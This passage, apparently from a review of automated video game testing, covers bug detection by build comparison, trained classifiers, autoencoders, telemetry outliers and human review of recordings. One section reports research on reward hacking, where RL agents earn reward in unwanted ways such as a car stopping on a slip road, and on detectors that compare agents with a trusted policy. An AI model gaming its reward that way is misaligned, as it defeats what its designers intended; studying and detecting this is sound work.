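| SAGE, top 90% of its tests | 58.6 | 119,423 |
| Recordings by human testers | 65.7 | 9,134 |

The top tenth of SAGE's tests triggered about 92% as many bugs as the top nine tenths, with an eighth as much play. The human recordings triggered more bugs in fewer steps, but each tester needed about six hours per update to make them.

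These figures measure whether play reached the known bugs, not whether SAGE could recognise them. Cai and colleagues had written a trigger condition for each bug and counted the bug as found when play met that condition. Outside the experiment, SAGE checks only whether a test can still reach its original goal. If it can't, SAGE marks the test as obsolete and flags it for human review or automatic replacement. The goal may be unreachable because the update removed it on purpose or because the update broke the game.

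Written descriptions of what the game should do could settle some of these cases. *Enhancing Automated Video Game Regression Testing through Behavior-Driven Development and Imitation Learning* (Mastain and Petrillo, 2026) proposes taking the expected behaviour from descriptions in ordinary language. This requires writing a specification, which comparing builds was supposed to make unnecessary.

Comparing two builds detects the lift bug only if an update introduced it. If both builds have the bug, the test passes. When someone repairs the lift, the old recording no longer reaches the exit, so the comparison reports the repair as a difference.

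A metamorphic relation could find the bug without a correct build. Making a solid wall thicker shouldn't affect a player who never passes through it. Suppose the lift pushes the character 0.6 m into a wall 1 m thick, and the engine moves the character out by the shortest route, which leads to the far side. If the wall were 2 m thick, the shortest route would lead back to the near side, and the run would no longer end at 12 seconds. But a thicker wall can also block a corridor that players are supposed to use, so a person would still have to check each difference.

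## Can a program learn to spot bugs from images or play logs?

The checks above depend on something a person supplies, such as a rule, a speed limit, a trusted build or a relation between two runs. Early work on finding visual faults in games had the same limit. Nantes, Brown and Maire (2008), in *A Framework for the Semi-Automatic Testing of Video Games*, built a detector for shadows with blocky edges. It removes everything except the shadows from the image, looks for edges and corners, and reports any edge that bends at enough closely spaced corners. It detects only that fault, and someone has to design a new method for each other fault.

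Machine learning uses examples instead of hand-written rules. A classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled as buggy or normal. It needs many examples of bugs, which are scarce, and it may miss a kind of bug that was not among them. An anomaly detector learns only from normal play, so it needs no examples of bugs. It flags whatever differs from normal play, but something unusual may not be a bug.

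### Classifiers trained on labelled bugs

In *GLIB*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2021) created bugs on purpose because examples were scarce. They first studied 201 screenshots of real graphical glitches from NetEase's mobile games. In 56% of them, blocks of the wrong colour covered part of the screen. Others showed random noise, a repeated piece of the picture or the remains of the previous frame. The researchers traced many glitches to a few programming mistakes, such as switching off one of the virtual cameras that draw the scene. They then put these mistakes into two games and collected about 6,800 glitched screenshots and as many normal ones.

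The test used 192 real glitches from bug reports on other games, along with 365 normal screenshots. The classifier found all but one of the glitches and raised no false alarms. Its success depended heavily on the training examples. The same network found only 56% of the glitches when the researchers trained it on the hundred or so real ones from the two games, and 68% when they trained it on normal screenshots with coloured blocks and noise painted on.

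GLIB also worked on games outside its training data. The researchers ran it on 2,100 screenshots from 14 more games, made with various engines, and reported 53 glitches to the developers, who confirmed and fixed 48. One likely reason it worked is that a block of random colour looks wrong in almost any game. Recall is unknown because nobody listed all the glitches in those screenshots.

Subtler faults are harder to detect. Yi, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Co-Finetuning Approach for Visual Bug Detection in Video Games*, looked for "pops", where an object suddenly appears, vanishes or changes in detail as the player moves. A single frame can't show a pop, so the researchers took four successive frames, converted them to grey and subtracted each from the next. They gave the three differences to a network as if they were the three colour channels of one image.

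The team, from Microsoft's Xbox studios, tested the method on two experimental games and a commercial combat game. They measured mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector. A detection counted only if the network also marked roughly where the pop was. The method scored 0.938 on an experimental game set in a park, 0.349 on an indoor shooter and only 0.164 on the commercial game, even though the training data included more than 4,600 labelled pops from that game.

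Labelled pops from the other games helped. In a version of the system with a different image network, leaving them out cut the score on the commercial game from 0.154 to 0.062. But the researchers always also trained the system on the game they were testing, so these results don't show how it would perform on an unseen game.

### Several bugs in the same clip

In *Multi-Label Perceptual Bug Detection in Video Games using Deep Learning*, Rifaat, Morosov and Zaman (2026) trained a classifier to name every bug in a short video clip. Eleven volunteers played three open-source games (a horror game, a kart racer and a shooter) while a program inserted five kinds of visual bug, up to three kinds at a time. The researchers cut the recordings into 77,969 two-second clips at eight frames per second. About 66% of the clips contained no bug.

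Their model first extracts visual features from each frame. A second network then reads the sequence of features forwards and backwards, which lets it use what happens both before and after a given frame. The model had an F1 score of 85.78% on the test clips. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is high only if both of its components are high. On clips whose only bug was a distorted object shape, it fell to 55.1%. Clips with three bugs were often easier than clips with one, probably because they contained more visible evidence.

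Three other models scored between 18% and 20%, including one that differed mainly in the type of network that read the sequence. Rifaat and colleagues suggest that their model makes better use of context. But the gap is so large that the training settings, which were the same for all the video models, may have suited the others badly.

The study doesn't measure transfer to new games, because clips from the same three games appear in both the training and the test data. The inserted bugs also began and ended together, which real bugs rarely do. *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* (2026) argues that trained classifiers are generally limited by their dependence on data from particular games and on categories chosen in advance. GLIB is a partial exception, since it transferred to new games but looked for a narrow range of glitches.

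Videos that players publish are another source of examples. In *Using Gameplay Videos for Detecting Issues in Video Games*, Guglielmi, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023) present GELID, a system that uses the captions of such videos to find moments when something goes wrong. They tested its steps on 604 segments from 80 hours of video of three games. GELID did well enough at cutting the videos into segments and grouping segments that showed the same issue, but it did not sort segments by type of problem well enough for practical use.

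### How an autoencoder scores a frame

An anomaly detector needs a way to measure how far a picture is from normal. Wilkins and Stathis used an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it. They tested it in World of Bugs, a platform they built in Unity, where an agent walks around a 3D room and sees it in first person. The method has five steps:

1. The first network, the encoder, takes a frame of 84 by 84 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that is 21,168 numbers, which the encoder reduces to 512.
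2. The second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the whole frame from those 512 numbers.
3. During training, an algorithm adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt frames resemble the originals. All the training frames come from normal play.
4. For a new frame, the system calculates the reconstruction error, Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where xᵢ is a value in the original frame and x̂ᵢ is the same value in the rebuilt one.
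5. If the error exceeds a threshold, the system flags the frame.

The 512 numbers can't describe every possible picture, so the networks become best at rebuilding the pictures they see most often. Suppose a pixel on a brown crate has the colour values (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and the decoder rebuilds it as (0.58, 0.41, 0.22). The error is 0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.0009. If the crate loses its texture, and the engine draws it in bright pink, (1, 0, 1), a decoder that was never trained on pink might rebuild the pixel as (0.7, 0.3, 0.4). The error is then 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.54, which is 600 times as large, even though the system was given no description of a missing texture.

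### What the autoencoder found in World of Bugs

Wilkins and Stathis trained the autoencoder on 300,000 normal frames from 60 sessions. They tested it on about 500,000 other frames, roughly 50,000 for each of ten kinds of bug, though most of these frames were normal. The labels came from a second virtual camera that drew only the faulty parts of the scene. The table below uses the lowest label threshold, which counts a frame as buggy if even one pixel is faulty.

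| Bug | What happens | Area under precision-recall curve | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black screen | The game draws nothing | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Missing texture | An object has one plain colour | 0.973 | 0.983 |
| Boundary hole | The player leaves the level | 0.939 | 0.981 |
| Corrupted geometry | Parts of an object are out of place | 0.934 | 0.957 |
| Camera clipping | The player sees through a nearby surface | 0.748 | 0.853 |
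| Screen tearing | Parts of different frames appear together | 0.676 | 0.692 |
| Z-fighting | Two surfaces in the same place flicker | 0.600 | 0.789 |
| Corrupted texture | The pattern on a surface is wrong | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Z-clipping | An object appears in front of things that should hide it | 0.319 | 0.812 |
| Geometry clipping | The player walks through an object | 0.156 | 0.742 |

Both measures cover all possible thresholds. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and an area of 1 under it is perfect. Random guessing gets an area about equal to the share of frames that are buggy. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of normal frames wrongly flagged. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen buggy frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gets 0.5.

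The autoencoder does worst at detecting when the player walks through objects, because the game saves work by drawing only the outside of each surface. When the player is completely inside a crate, the crate disappears and the screen shows the ordinary room behind it. The autoencoder rebuilds that room well, so the error is low. The frame is still labeled buggy because the camera that provides the labels also draws the inside surfaces.

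For this bug, the ROC score of 0.742 makes the detector look much better than it is. A detector with that score might catch 60% of buggy frames while flagging 25% of normal ones. If 50 of 1,000 frames were buggy, it would flag 30 of them along with about 238 normal frames, so its precision would be only 11%. The ROC curve would be the same if half the frames were buggy, because it is calculated from separate rates for buggy and normal frames. The precision-recall curve gets worse as bugs become rarer, which is closer to a tester's experience.

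A detector that scores low on single frames can still be useful. Wilkins and Stathis point out that a developer needs only one flagged frame, such as the moment the player crosses the crate's surface, and can watch the rest of the recording to see what happened. That moment looks much like camera clipping, which the autoencoder detected far better.

A bigger limitation is that the training required a bug-free version of the game, which a studio seldom has during development. The researchers suggest training on one version, looking for differences in the next, and having a person decide which differences are bugs. As with any comparison between builds, deliberate changes also look abnormal.

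### Comparing each frame with the next

A change between frames can be abnormal even when each frame looks normal on its own. In *A Metric Learning Approach to Anomaly Detection in Video Games*, Wilkins, Watkins and Stathis (2020) trained a network to map each frame to a point in an abstract space, with successive frames close together and other frames further apart. They used the distance between one frame and the next as the anomaly score.

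Tests of the learned distance covered seven Atari games with artificial bugs. *Learning to Identify Bugs in Video Games* (Wilkins, 2023), a doctoral thesis, gives detailed results for *Beam Rider*, in which the screen flashes whenever an enemy hits the player. Measuring how much the pixels change confuses these flashes with bugs, and its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.151 for flickering and 0.110 for lag, compared with 0.997 and 0.916 for the learned distance. On frozen frames, the learned distance scored 0.049, which is no better than guessing and worse than a simple frame counter would do. Two identical frames are at the same point, so the distance between them is zero and the freeze looks normal.

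The thesis also tests the method on unintended shortcuts. In a small maze seen from above, Wilkins trained the network on 50,000 normal observations, enough to include every legal move. He then removed collision detection from the inner walls. Every step through a wall got a higher score than any normal step, so a single threshold separated the two. In a large 3D game, no training set could contain every legal move, and some of the missing moves would raise false alarms.

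In *Automatic Bug Detection in Games using LSTM Networks*, Rifaat and colleagues also treat bugs as anomalies. Their method processes a sliding window of frames, then groups flagged frames that look alike. This could save work, because a tester can examine a group instead of each frame.

### Why most of the flags may be false

The rarity of bugs lowers precision even more when a detector checks every frame instead of every clip. An hour of play at 60 frames per second contains 216,000 frames. Suppose 20 of them are faulty, and the detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of normal frames. It would flag 18 faulty frames and about 2,160 normal ones, for a precision of about 0.8%.

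- It flags 0.9 × 20 = 18 faulty frames.
- It also flags 0.01 × 215,980, or about 2,160 normal frames.
- Its precision is 18 / (18 + 2,160), or about 0.8%.

For half of its flags to be real bugs, the detector could wrongly flag only about one normal frame in 12,000. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 0.8% to 0.9%.

Grouping neighbouring frames makes the flagged frames easier to review, because successive frames look alike and false alarms tend to come in runs. If the 2,160 false flags formed 36 runs of one second each, and the 18 real ones formed a single run, a person would have 37 short clips to watch. Only one would show a bug, but watching them all would take a minute or two. Wilkins and Stathis suggest sorting frames by anomaly score so that a developer can start with the most anomalous.

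Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of bugs than real play does. About a third of the images in GLIB's main test showed glitches, as did about a third of Rifaat and colleagues' clips. GLIB's perfect precision is also less certain than it looks, because a detector that wrongly flagged 0.8% of normal screenshots would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms among 365 of them. The 48 confirmed reports from unseen games are therefore stronger evidence than the test results that GLIB would be useful in practice.

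### Outliers in the logs

Telemetry, meaning numerical logs of play such as positions, times, scores and items, takes much less space than video. It also contains information that no single frame has, such as how long a level took. The simplest test measures how many standard deviations a value is from the average:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

In the lift example, suppose earlier players took 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6 seconds. The 12-second finish has z = (12 − 60) / 6 = −8, so it stands out even though every frame after the character leaves the wall looks ordinary.

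Real completion times are messier. If a few players leave the game running while they are away, the average might rise to 75 seconds and the standard deviation to 40. The lift run then has a z of only about −1.6, which is not unusual. Quartiles are less sensitive to a few extreme values. If the middle half of players take between 52 and 70 seconds, a common rule flags anything below 52 − 1.5 × (70 − 52) = 25 seconds, which still includes the lift run.

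A program often needs to check scores and item totals together with other values. A score of 5,000 points and a two-minute session may each be common, but 5,000 points in two minutes could mean that a player has found a way to collect the same reward repeatedly. Each additional test also adds false alarms. If a studio tests 200 independent values and each test wrongly flags 1% of normal sessions, about 87% of normal sessions will have at least one flag.

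From recorded positions, a program can estimate how often players visit each part of a level. Wilkins illustrates this with an agent that wanders around a square room and eventually escapes through the boundary. The program adds up bell curves centered on the recorded positions, much as Neatest does with activations, and treats places with a low total as abnormal. This catches the escape, but it also marks the room's top left corner as abnormal because the agent had hardly been there. The example includes no precision or recall figures for a real game.

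Duplicating currency makes the total wrong even when no player's wealth is an outlier. In DeLap and colleagues' example, two players gain 30 coins each time they interrupt a transfer. If they do it 200 times an hour, they gain 6,000 coins, and a check on how fast players' wealth grows will probably flag them. If they do it five times an hour, they gain 150, which may be less than an honest player earns from quests.

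A ledger can detect the slower method too. Suppose all players had a total of 10 million coins yesterday. Since then, the game has paid out 300,000 and taken back 250,000 in shops and fees, so the total should be 10,050,000. If it is 10,090,000, 40,000 coins have no recorded source. This check doesn't identify the players responsible, and it works only if the game logs every legitimate source of coins. It is also a rule that someone wrote rather than one a program learned from examples.

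### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

When an agent is playing, testers can also examine its choices. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether comparing an agent's policy with a trusted one could reveal reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in an unwanted way.

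One example is a traffic simulation in which an agent controls a car joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Small networks learn to merge, but larger ones learn to stop the car on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway never have to slow down. This raises the average speed, but the stopped car never completes its journey. In several tasks, this kind of change in behaviour came suddenly as the networks got bigger.

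To detect it, Pan and colleagues created a benchmark called Polynomaly. It provides a trusted policy that performs acceptably, along with other policies that the detector has to judge. The detector runs an unknown policy and, at regular intervals, asks which actions the trusted policy would take in the same situation. It then measures how different the two sets of probabilities are. One measure is based on the Hellinger distance, which for a list of separate actions is:

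½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two policies give to action i. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the policies never choose the same action. If one policy brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, while the other brakes with probability 0.2 and accelerates with probability 0.8, the distance is about 0.29. The detector then uses either the average distance over the run or the difference between the largest and smallest distances.

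The benchmark has five tasks, four about traffic and one about managing an epidemic. No detector worked on all of them, so a user wouldn't know in advance which one to trust. A detector using the average Jensen-Shannon divergence had an area under the ROC curve of 0.889 on one traffic task but 0.452 on the epidemic task, slightly worse than guessing. One using the range of Hellinger distances had 0.881 on the epidemic task but only 0.571 on one of the traffic tasks.

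These numbers are also imprecise, because each task has only 10 to 23 policies. The smallest task has seven bad policies and three good ones, which makes 21 good-bad pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly raises the score by almost 5 percentage points. In addition, one of the researchers decided which policies were bad.

None of the five tasks is a game, though the same study included the Atari game *Riverraid*. Some agents exploited a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level, earning a high reward for surviving without shooting. The researchers noticed this themselves and did not test the detectors on it.

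Comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy could easily miss the lift bug. The agent only has to step forward at an odd moment, and a trusted policy in the same position might do the same. Comparing the places they reach is more revealing, since a trusted agent would seldom get to the exit without passing through the rest of the level. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the states that two policies visit and penalizes the difference during training. In its experiments, this could prevent reward hacking while still letting agents improve on their starting policy.

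*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested how far such a penalty can go. It considers an agent's reward J, its distance D from a safe policy, and a weight λ that sets the strength of the penalty:

F = J − λD

Suppose the safe policy earns 10 points and has a distance of 0, a legitimate improvement earns 14 with a distance of 2, and an exploit earns 30 with a distance of 3. The improvement beats the safe policy only if λ is below 2 and beats the exploit only if λ is above 16, so no value of λ makes it beat both. This happens because an exploit can earn far more points than a legitimate improvement while having only a slightly larger distance. The study looked for a suitable weight in four small grid games, with ten training runs each, and in many cases found none.

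### Rare is not wrong, and common is not right

The same difficulty affects every anomaly detector. Designers make many game events rare on purpose. Wilkins gives the examples of a secret area that opens only after a particular sequence of actions and an item that appears by chance. A detector trained on ordinary play will flag both. More data would help only if it included such events.

Exploring agents make this worse because they look for unfamiliar situations. In Gordillo and colleagues' system, an agent received a larger reward for visiting places that agents had rarely been. An anomaly detector scores rarity in almost the same way, so one trained on human play may flag much of what a good exploring agent does. For example, it may flag an agent that spends ten minutes jumping against a wall, even if the wall works correctly.

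Training the detector on the exploring agent's own play reduces these alarms, but then what counts as normal depends on where that agent went. Wilkins compares this to a photographer who prefers exotic birds. A program trained only on those photographs might classify a chicken as the rarest bird of all. An agent that visits every state equally often covers a bug-free game well, but if the game already has bugs, it makes them look as common as everything else.

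If a fault is common in the training data, the detector learns it as part of the game. An autoencoder trained on sessions where a crate was always pink will rebuild the pink crate accurately. If players can walk through every wall in the training version, the detector will treat that as normal. Wilkins suggests training on a wider range of games, since walls are solid in most of them. This helps with behavior that would be a fault in almost any game, but other faults depend on context, such as a physics bug that throws a player into the sky and can look just like a jump pad.

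Exploits are especially likely to become common, because players share them and learning agents repeat whatever earns a high reward. Suppose 30% of recorded runs now use the lift and finish in 12 seconds, while the others still take about a minute. The lower quartile falls to 12 seconds and the upper quartile stays near 68. The rule that caught the lift run earlier would now flag a fast run only if it took less than 12 − 1.5 × (68 − 12) = −72 seconds, which is impossible.

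A studio can avoid this by keeping its reference data separate from new play, for example by using only recordings that someone has checked. A plot of all the completion times would also show two peaks, one at 12 seconds and one near 60. Someone would still have to watch a run from the 12-second peak to find out how those players finished so quickly.

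## How well do people find bugs in recorded play?

A person who watches one of those 12-second runs will see the character slide through a wall and know at once that something is wrong. Everyone knows that walls are solid, and people who play such games also know that designers don't intend players to skip a minute of obstacles. A viewer therefore doesn't need a written rule about the gate or hundreds of normal runs for comparison.

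Some bugs can't be defined without this kind of knowledge. *Know Your Bugs* (Coppola, Fulcini and Strada, 2024) sorts the faults mentioned in 29 publications on automated game testing into 26 types. One is the "unintended path to goal", where a player exploits an error in the level to get somewhere that should be out of reach. Another is the "exploitable feature", which players use in unintended ways to gain an advantage. The lift fits both descriptions. Only one publication covers each of these types, while eight cover rendering faults.

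Experienced testers also know the particular game, and Butt and colleagues note that the industry relies on this accumulated knowledge. Without it, even a number on the screen can be hard to interpret. Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models* that 90 frames per second may be a fault in a game that should run at 120 but would be fine in a game designed for 60.

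### From a recording to a bug report

A reviewer first has to choose what to watch, because automated play produces far more video than anyone has time for. *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, written partly at Electronic Arts, describes hundreds of hours of automated play running overnight to check for crashes and instability. Nobody watches most of this footage in full unless they suspect a critical error.

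Reviewers can save time by looking at still frames instead of video. Lu, Senchenko and colleagues extracted keyframes, which a video file stores as complete pictures, often at moments when the scene changes sharply. After they converted 247 bug videos to a standard format, the keyframes made up 1.9% of all frames but showed the bug in all but three videos. In the original files, a third of the videos had no keyframe showing the bug. Stills also hide some faults, such as a flickering distant light, which is easy to notice in a video but is either on or off in a single frame.

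The reviewer then has to judge whether the behaviour is a bug and how much it matters. *Investigating the Prominence and Severity of Bugs and Glitches Within Games* (2025), which examines streamed play, considers a bug more severe if it affects every player or disrupts something basic, such as interacting with objects. In the shooter *Warzone*, a streamer and his friends all saw the sun glaring through the roofs of certain buildings. A recording of one player's screen wouldn't have shown that the others saw it too.

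Next, someone tries to reproduce the bug, which can be difficult even when the bug is real. Suppose the lift pushes the character through the wall in only 5% of attempts, because the timing has to be right. A tester who tries 20 times still has a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.95²⁰), and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Unlike a video alone, a recorded run that includes the exact inputs, the starting state and the random seed can make these repeated attempts unnecessary.

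Finally, the tester writes a report. According to Politowski and colleagues, the report usually contains a title, a short description and the steps that lead to the problem. They add that developers often struggle to repeat those steps, especially in a game where the same input can produce different results.

### How many recordings to watch

If a bug appears in a share p of all runs, and a reviewer watches n recordings chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them contains the bug is:

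1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an exploit that appears in 1% of runs, 100 recordings give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 300.

The reviewer also has to notice the exploit. If the reviewer notices it with probability q each time it appears, p in the formula becomes p × q. The table shows the results for a reviewer who notices half of the appearances.

| Share of runs with the exploit | Chance that 100 recordings contain it | Chance that the viewer notices it in those 100 | Recordings needed for a 95% chance of containing it | Recordings needed for a 95% chance of noticing it |
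|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 39% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The 39% in the second row is more than half of 63% because some samples contain the exploit more than once, so the viewer has several chances to recognize it. This assumes that the chances are independent. A viewer who mistakes the exploit for a deliberate shortcut will probably do so every time, and the probability of recognizing it is then closer to 32%.

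In the lift level, where a normal run takes a minute, watching 299 recordings takes about five hours, and watching 2,995 takes about 50 hours. By the same calculation, if a reviewer who would certainly notice the exploit watches 300 random recordings and doesn't see it, the studio can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than about 1% of runs. If the reviewer would notice it in only half the recordings where it appears, the limit is about 2%.

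These figures apply only to the collection that the recordings came from. A learning agent can discover an exploit late in training and then use it in most runs, so a sample from the first day may not include it. Drawing some recordings from each stage of training helps avoid this problem.

### Choosing better than at random

Sorting can save most of that time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs use the lift. A reviewer who watches the recordings in random order has to watch 91 on average to find one. If a program sorts the runs by finishing time, the lift runs come first and the reviewer has to watch only one. Sorting by anomaly score works the same way and doesn't require anyone to pick a measure such as time. But a run that goes through the wall and then wanders for a minute will end up in the middle of a list sorted by time. A reviewer can allow for this by watching some of the fastest runs, some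 of the slowest and some chosen at random.

Another approach is to start with the game features that players use most. *Prioritizing Natural Language Test Cases Based on Highly-Used Game Features* (Viggiato, Paas and Bezemer, 2023) does this for written instructions that testers carry out by hand. The paper's program identifies which features each test covers, then looks for an order that reaches the most-used features early without taking too long. A studio could order recordings the same way, although bugs in rarely visited areas would then be reviewed last.

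Grouping similar runs lets a reviewer watch just one or two from each group. The groups depend on what the program compares. Grouping runs by where they end puts the lift runs with all the others that reached the exit, while grouping by route puts the lift runs in their own group.

A map of visited positions can show every run at once, so even a single path through a wall can stand out. The researchers who tested agents at EA found their missing collider this way. Lu, Georgescu and Verwey, whose Go-Explore method was mentioned earlier, use the navigation mesh to classify the positions their agents reach as expected or unexpected, which gives a reviewer places to start. A map shows only where players went, so it wouldn't reveal a quest that ends after five kills instead of six.

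A program can also cut a long recording down to the moments when the agent's choice mattered most. Many learning agents estimate how much reward each action will bring. The program can subtract the lowest estimate from the highest and keep a few seconds around the largest differences. In a corridor, the estimates might be 41 for walking and 39 for waiting, a difference of 2. Beside the lift, they might be 95 for stepping on now and 40 for waiting, a difference of 55, so the summary would include the lift. This method works only if the agent has learned that taking the lift leads to a high reward. It will also miss bugs that don't depend on a choice, such as a floor that gives way wherever the agent steps.

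### Reveal-More and Differentia

Testers' time is limited, so it also helps to get more out of each session. *Reveal-More* (Chang, Aytemiz and Smith, 2019) combines human play with automatic exploration. *Analysis of Incremental Design Changes in Video Games with Automatic Exploration* (Chang, 2022) describes the method. A person plays for about 15 minutes while the system saves the complete game state every three seconds. A program then returns to each saved state and explores from there for a short time.

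Chang and colleagues tested Reveal-More on *Super Mario World* and a *Legend of Zelda* game, counting the different 16-pixel-wide map squares the character touched. Compared with separate human and automatic play of similar length, Reveal-More reached up to five times as many squares in the first game and up to twice as many in the second. In *Zelda*, the program couldn't get into the first dungeon by itself because, in 17 minutes of destroying shrubs, it never destroyed the one that opened the way. The human player had already got in, so the program could start from saved states inside the dungeon.

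The study measured coverage and didn't count bugs. Reveal-More improves the chance of reaching a broken state, but it produces much more play for somebody to examine.

Chang's dissertation addresses that problem with a separate tool, Differentia, which summarises how two versions of a game differ. A person plays each version for 15 minutes while the tool takes a screenshot every second, about 900 per version. An autoencoder turns each screenshot into a list of numbers, which a second algorithm uses to sort the screenshots into 30 groups. For each group, the reviewer sees a sample screenshot and an average picture from each version. A group with screenshots from only one version suggests that something has appeared or disappeared.

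In one trial, Chang compared *Super Mario World* with a copy that had different gravity. The tool sorted pictures from both versions into groups, and one group contained only pictures of a cutscene from the original game. In the altered copy, Mario flew off the screen during that scene and the game stopped responding. When Chang compared two recordings of the unmodified game, every group contained pictures from both, so the tool raised no false alarm. But the tool compares only what the screen looks like. Most levels looked the same under the new gravity, so the report didn't show well how differently they played.

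### Searching video by description

When a tester already knows what a bug looks like, a text search can find other recordings of it. In *CLIP meets GamePhysics*, Taesiri, Macklon and Bezemer (2022) built a search system using CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on over 400 million captioned pictures. One network turns text into a list of numbers and the other does the same for images, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. For a query such as "A horse in the air", the system compares the text with every frame of every video, takes the 1,000 closest frames, and ranks the videos by how many of those frames they contain.

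The researchers collected 26,954 short clips from a Reddit forum where players post strange physics. They searched clips from eight open-world games using 44 bug descriptions and checked the first five results for each. On average, about 66% of the results matched. They call this figure recall, but it is a form of precision. Calculating recall would require the total number of matching clips in the collection, which nobody knew. Some errors came from confusing similar objects. For example, a search for a burning car returned a burning aeroplane.

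The query closest to the lift bug was "A person stuck inside a wall", and only one or two of its five results matched, depending on the version of CLIP. The lift bug would probably be harder to find, because the character is inside the wall for only a fraction of a second. Ranking videos by their number of matching frames favours bugs that stay on screen. The researchers also describe ranking each video by its best frame, which suits brief events better but lets one misleading frame push an irrelevant video to the top.

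In a follow-up study, *Searching bug instances in gameplay video repositories*, Taesiri, Macklon and colleagues (2024) measured how much time such a search could save, using 220 hand-labelled clips from an *Assassin's Creed* game. With the best model, 49% of searches had a matching clip among the first ten results and 83% among the first 50. With the clips in random order, the figures were 9% and 32%. The system shows each result as a short animation that takes about a second to check, so a reviewer can check 50 in under a minute.

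All 220 clips showed a bug, so the test measured how well the system finds one known bug among others. It didn't measure how many false matches a search would return from ordinary recordings, most of which contain no bug. Someone also has to describe the bug first, so the method is better for finding more examples of a reported problem than for discovering a new one.

Other researchers train programs to find the parts of a video that contain bugs without using a query (for example, Truelove, Rong and colleagues, *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, 2023). Lu, Senchenko and colleagues note that several such methods divide videos using the player's spoken commentary, which developers' own recordings lack. Recordings of an agent's play also lack commentary.

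### What viewers miss and where they disagree

None of these studies measures how often people overlook a visible bug. The nearest evidence comes from Lu, Senchenko and colleagues, who examined 350 videos that developers or testers had attached to bug reports for a popular shooter. Although each video came with a description of the problem, only 247 showed a bug that was easy to spot without ambiguity. The share ranged from 49 of 50 videos about lighting and shadows to 23 of 50 about animation and visual effects.

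The other 103 videos can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because some bugs have no visible effect and some videos show correct behaviour for comparison. But the researchers say that people often have to watch a video several times before they spot the bug, although the typical video lasts only nine seconds. The automated test recordings in *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* last 24 minutes on average and come with no description of what to look for.

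Disagreement is just as poorly measured, because many studies rely on one person's judgement. A single researcher labelled all 19,738 keyframes in the recordings from those automated tests. For *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026), a language model drafted descriptions of segments under ten seconds long, and people who knew games well but weren't professional testers corrected them. This saves work, and the annotators could tell when several drafts described the same glitch. But a viewer who starts from a draft may pay less attention to what it leaves out.

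A studio could measure disagreement by giving the same recordings to two reviewers, but the overall rate of agreement can be misleading when reviewers flag few clips. Suppose each reviewer flags five of 100 clips and only one clip is on both lists. They agree on 92 clips, but 91 of those are clips that neither flagged. They agree on only one of the nine clips that at least one of them flagged.

Two independent reviews can also give a rough estimate of how many bugs both reviewers missed. If reviewer A finds 12 bugs and reviewer B finds 10, with 6 in common, then A found 60% of B's bugs. If A also found 60% of all the bugs, the total is 12 / 0.6 = 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. The real number is probably higher, because a bug that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other.

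Some disagreements are about intent. A tester may accurately report a shortcut that the designer included deliberately, and the designer then closes the report. Many such reports in a studio's records would suggest that testers need better information about the design rather than more time to watch.

### Players as reviewers

A studio might prefer to release the game and let players find the bugs its testers missed. If an exploit appears in 0.1% of sessions, a reviewer who watches 100 recorded sessions probably won't see it, but 30,000 players who each play one session will encounter it about 30 times.

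Chang's experience with a modification he maintained for the game *RimWorld* shows how well this can work. It had about 30,000 active users, and each update usually brought at most six bug reports, but one morning he found nearly 50. He had accidentally deleted a decimal point from a settings file, changing 0.01 to 001, which the game read as 1. This made any character wearing underwear immune to bullets, fire and explosions. The game didn't crash or report an error, but players recognised the problem overnight, and Chang fixed it within half a day.

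Few exploits are so obvious, and players who benefit from one have a reason not to report it. Even streamers, who run into bugs in front of an audience, are unlikely to report them to the developers, according to the replication package of *Using Gameplay Videos for Detecting Issues in Video Games*. A large crowd of testers also covers less than its size suggests. In *Improving Crowd-Supported GUI Testing with Structural Guidance*, which studied ordinary software rather than games, Chen, Pandey and colleagues observed that testers working in parallel tend to follow the same few common paths.

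Bugs can also do the developer far more harm than half a day of complaints. Butt and colleagues give the example of *Cyberpunk 2077*, which spent seven years in development and then disappeared from the PlayStation Store because of its poor quality. They cite a report that its developer's shares lost more than 75% of their value after the launch, although bugs may not explain all of that fall. In an online game, some of the damage can outlast the bug. If players find a way to duplicate coins, an update can stop them from making more, but the extra coins are still in circulation.

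## Can a language model judge whether a game is broken?

Human testers judge a game partly by their experience of other games and the real world, as Wilkins and Stathis note. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, has picked up much of this general knowledge. Nobody has to write a rule that a quest that requires six wolves shouldn't end after five. A vision-language model, which is also trained on images, has similar knowledge of what should appear on the screen. Either model could act as an oracle for a game without written rules, provided the game resembles others.

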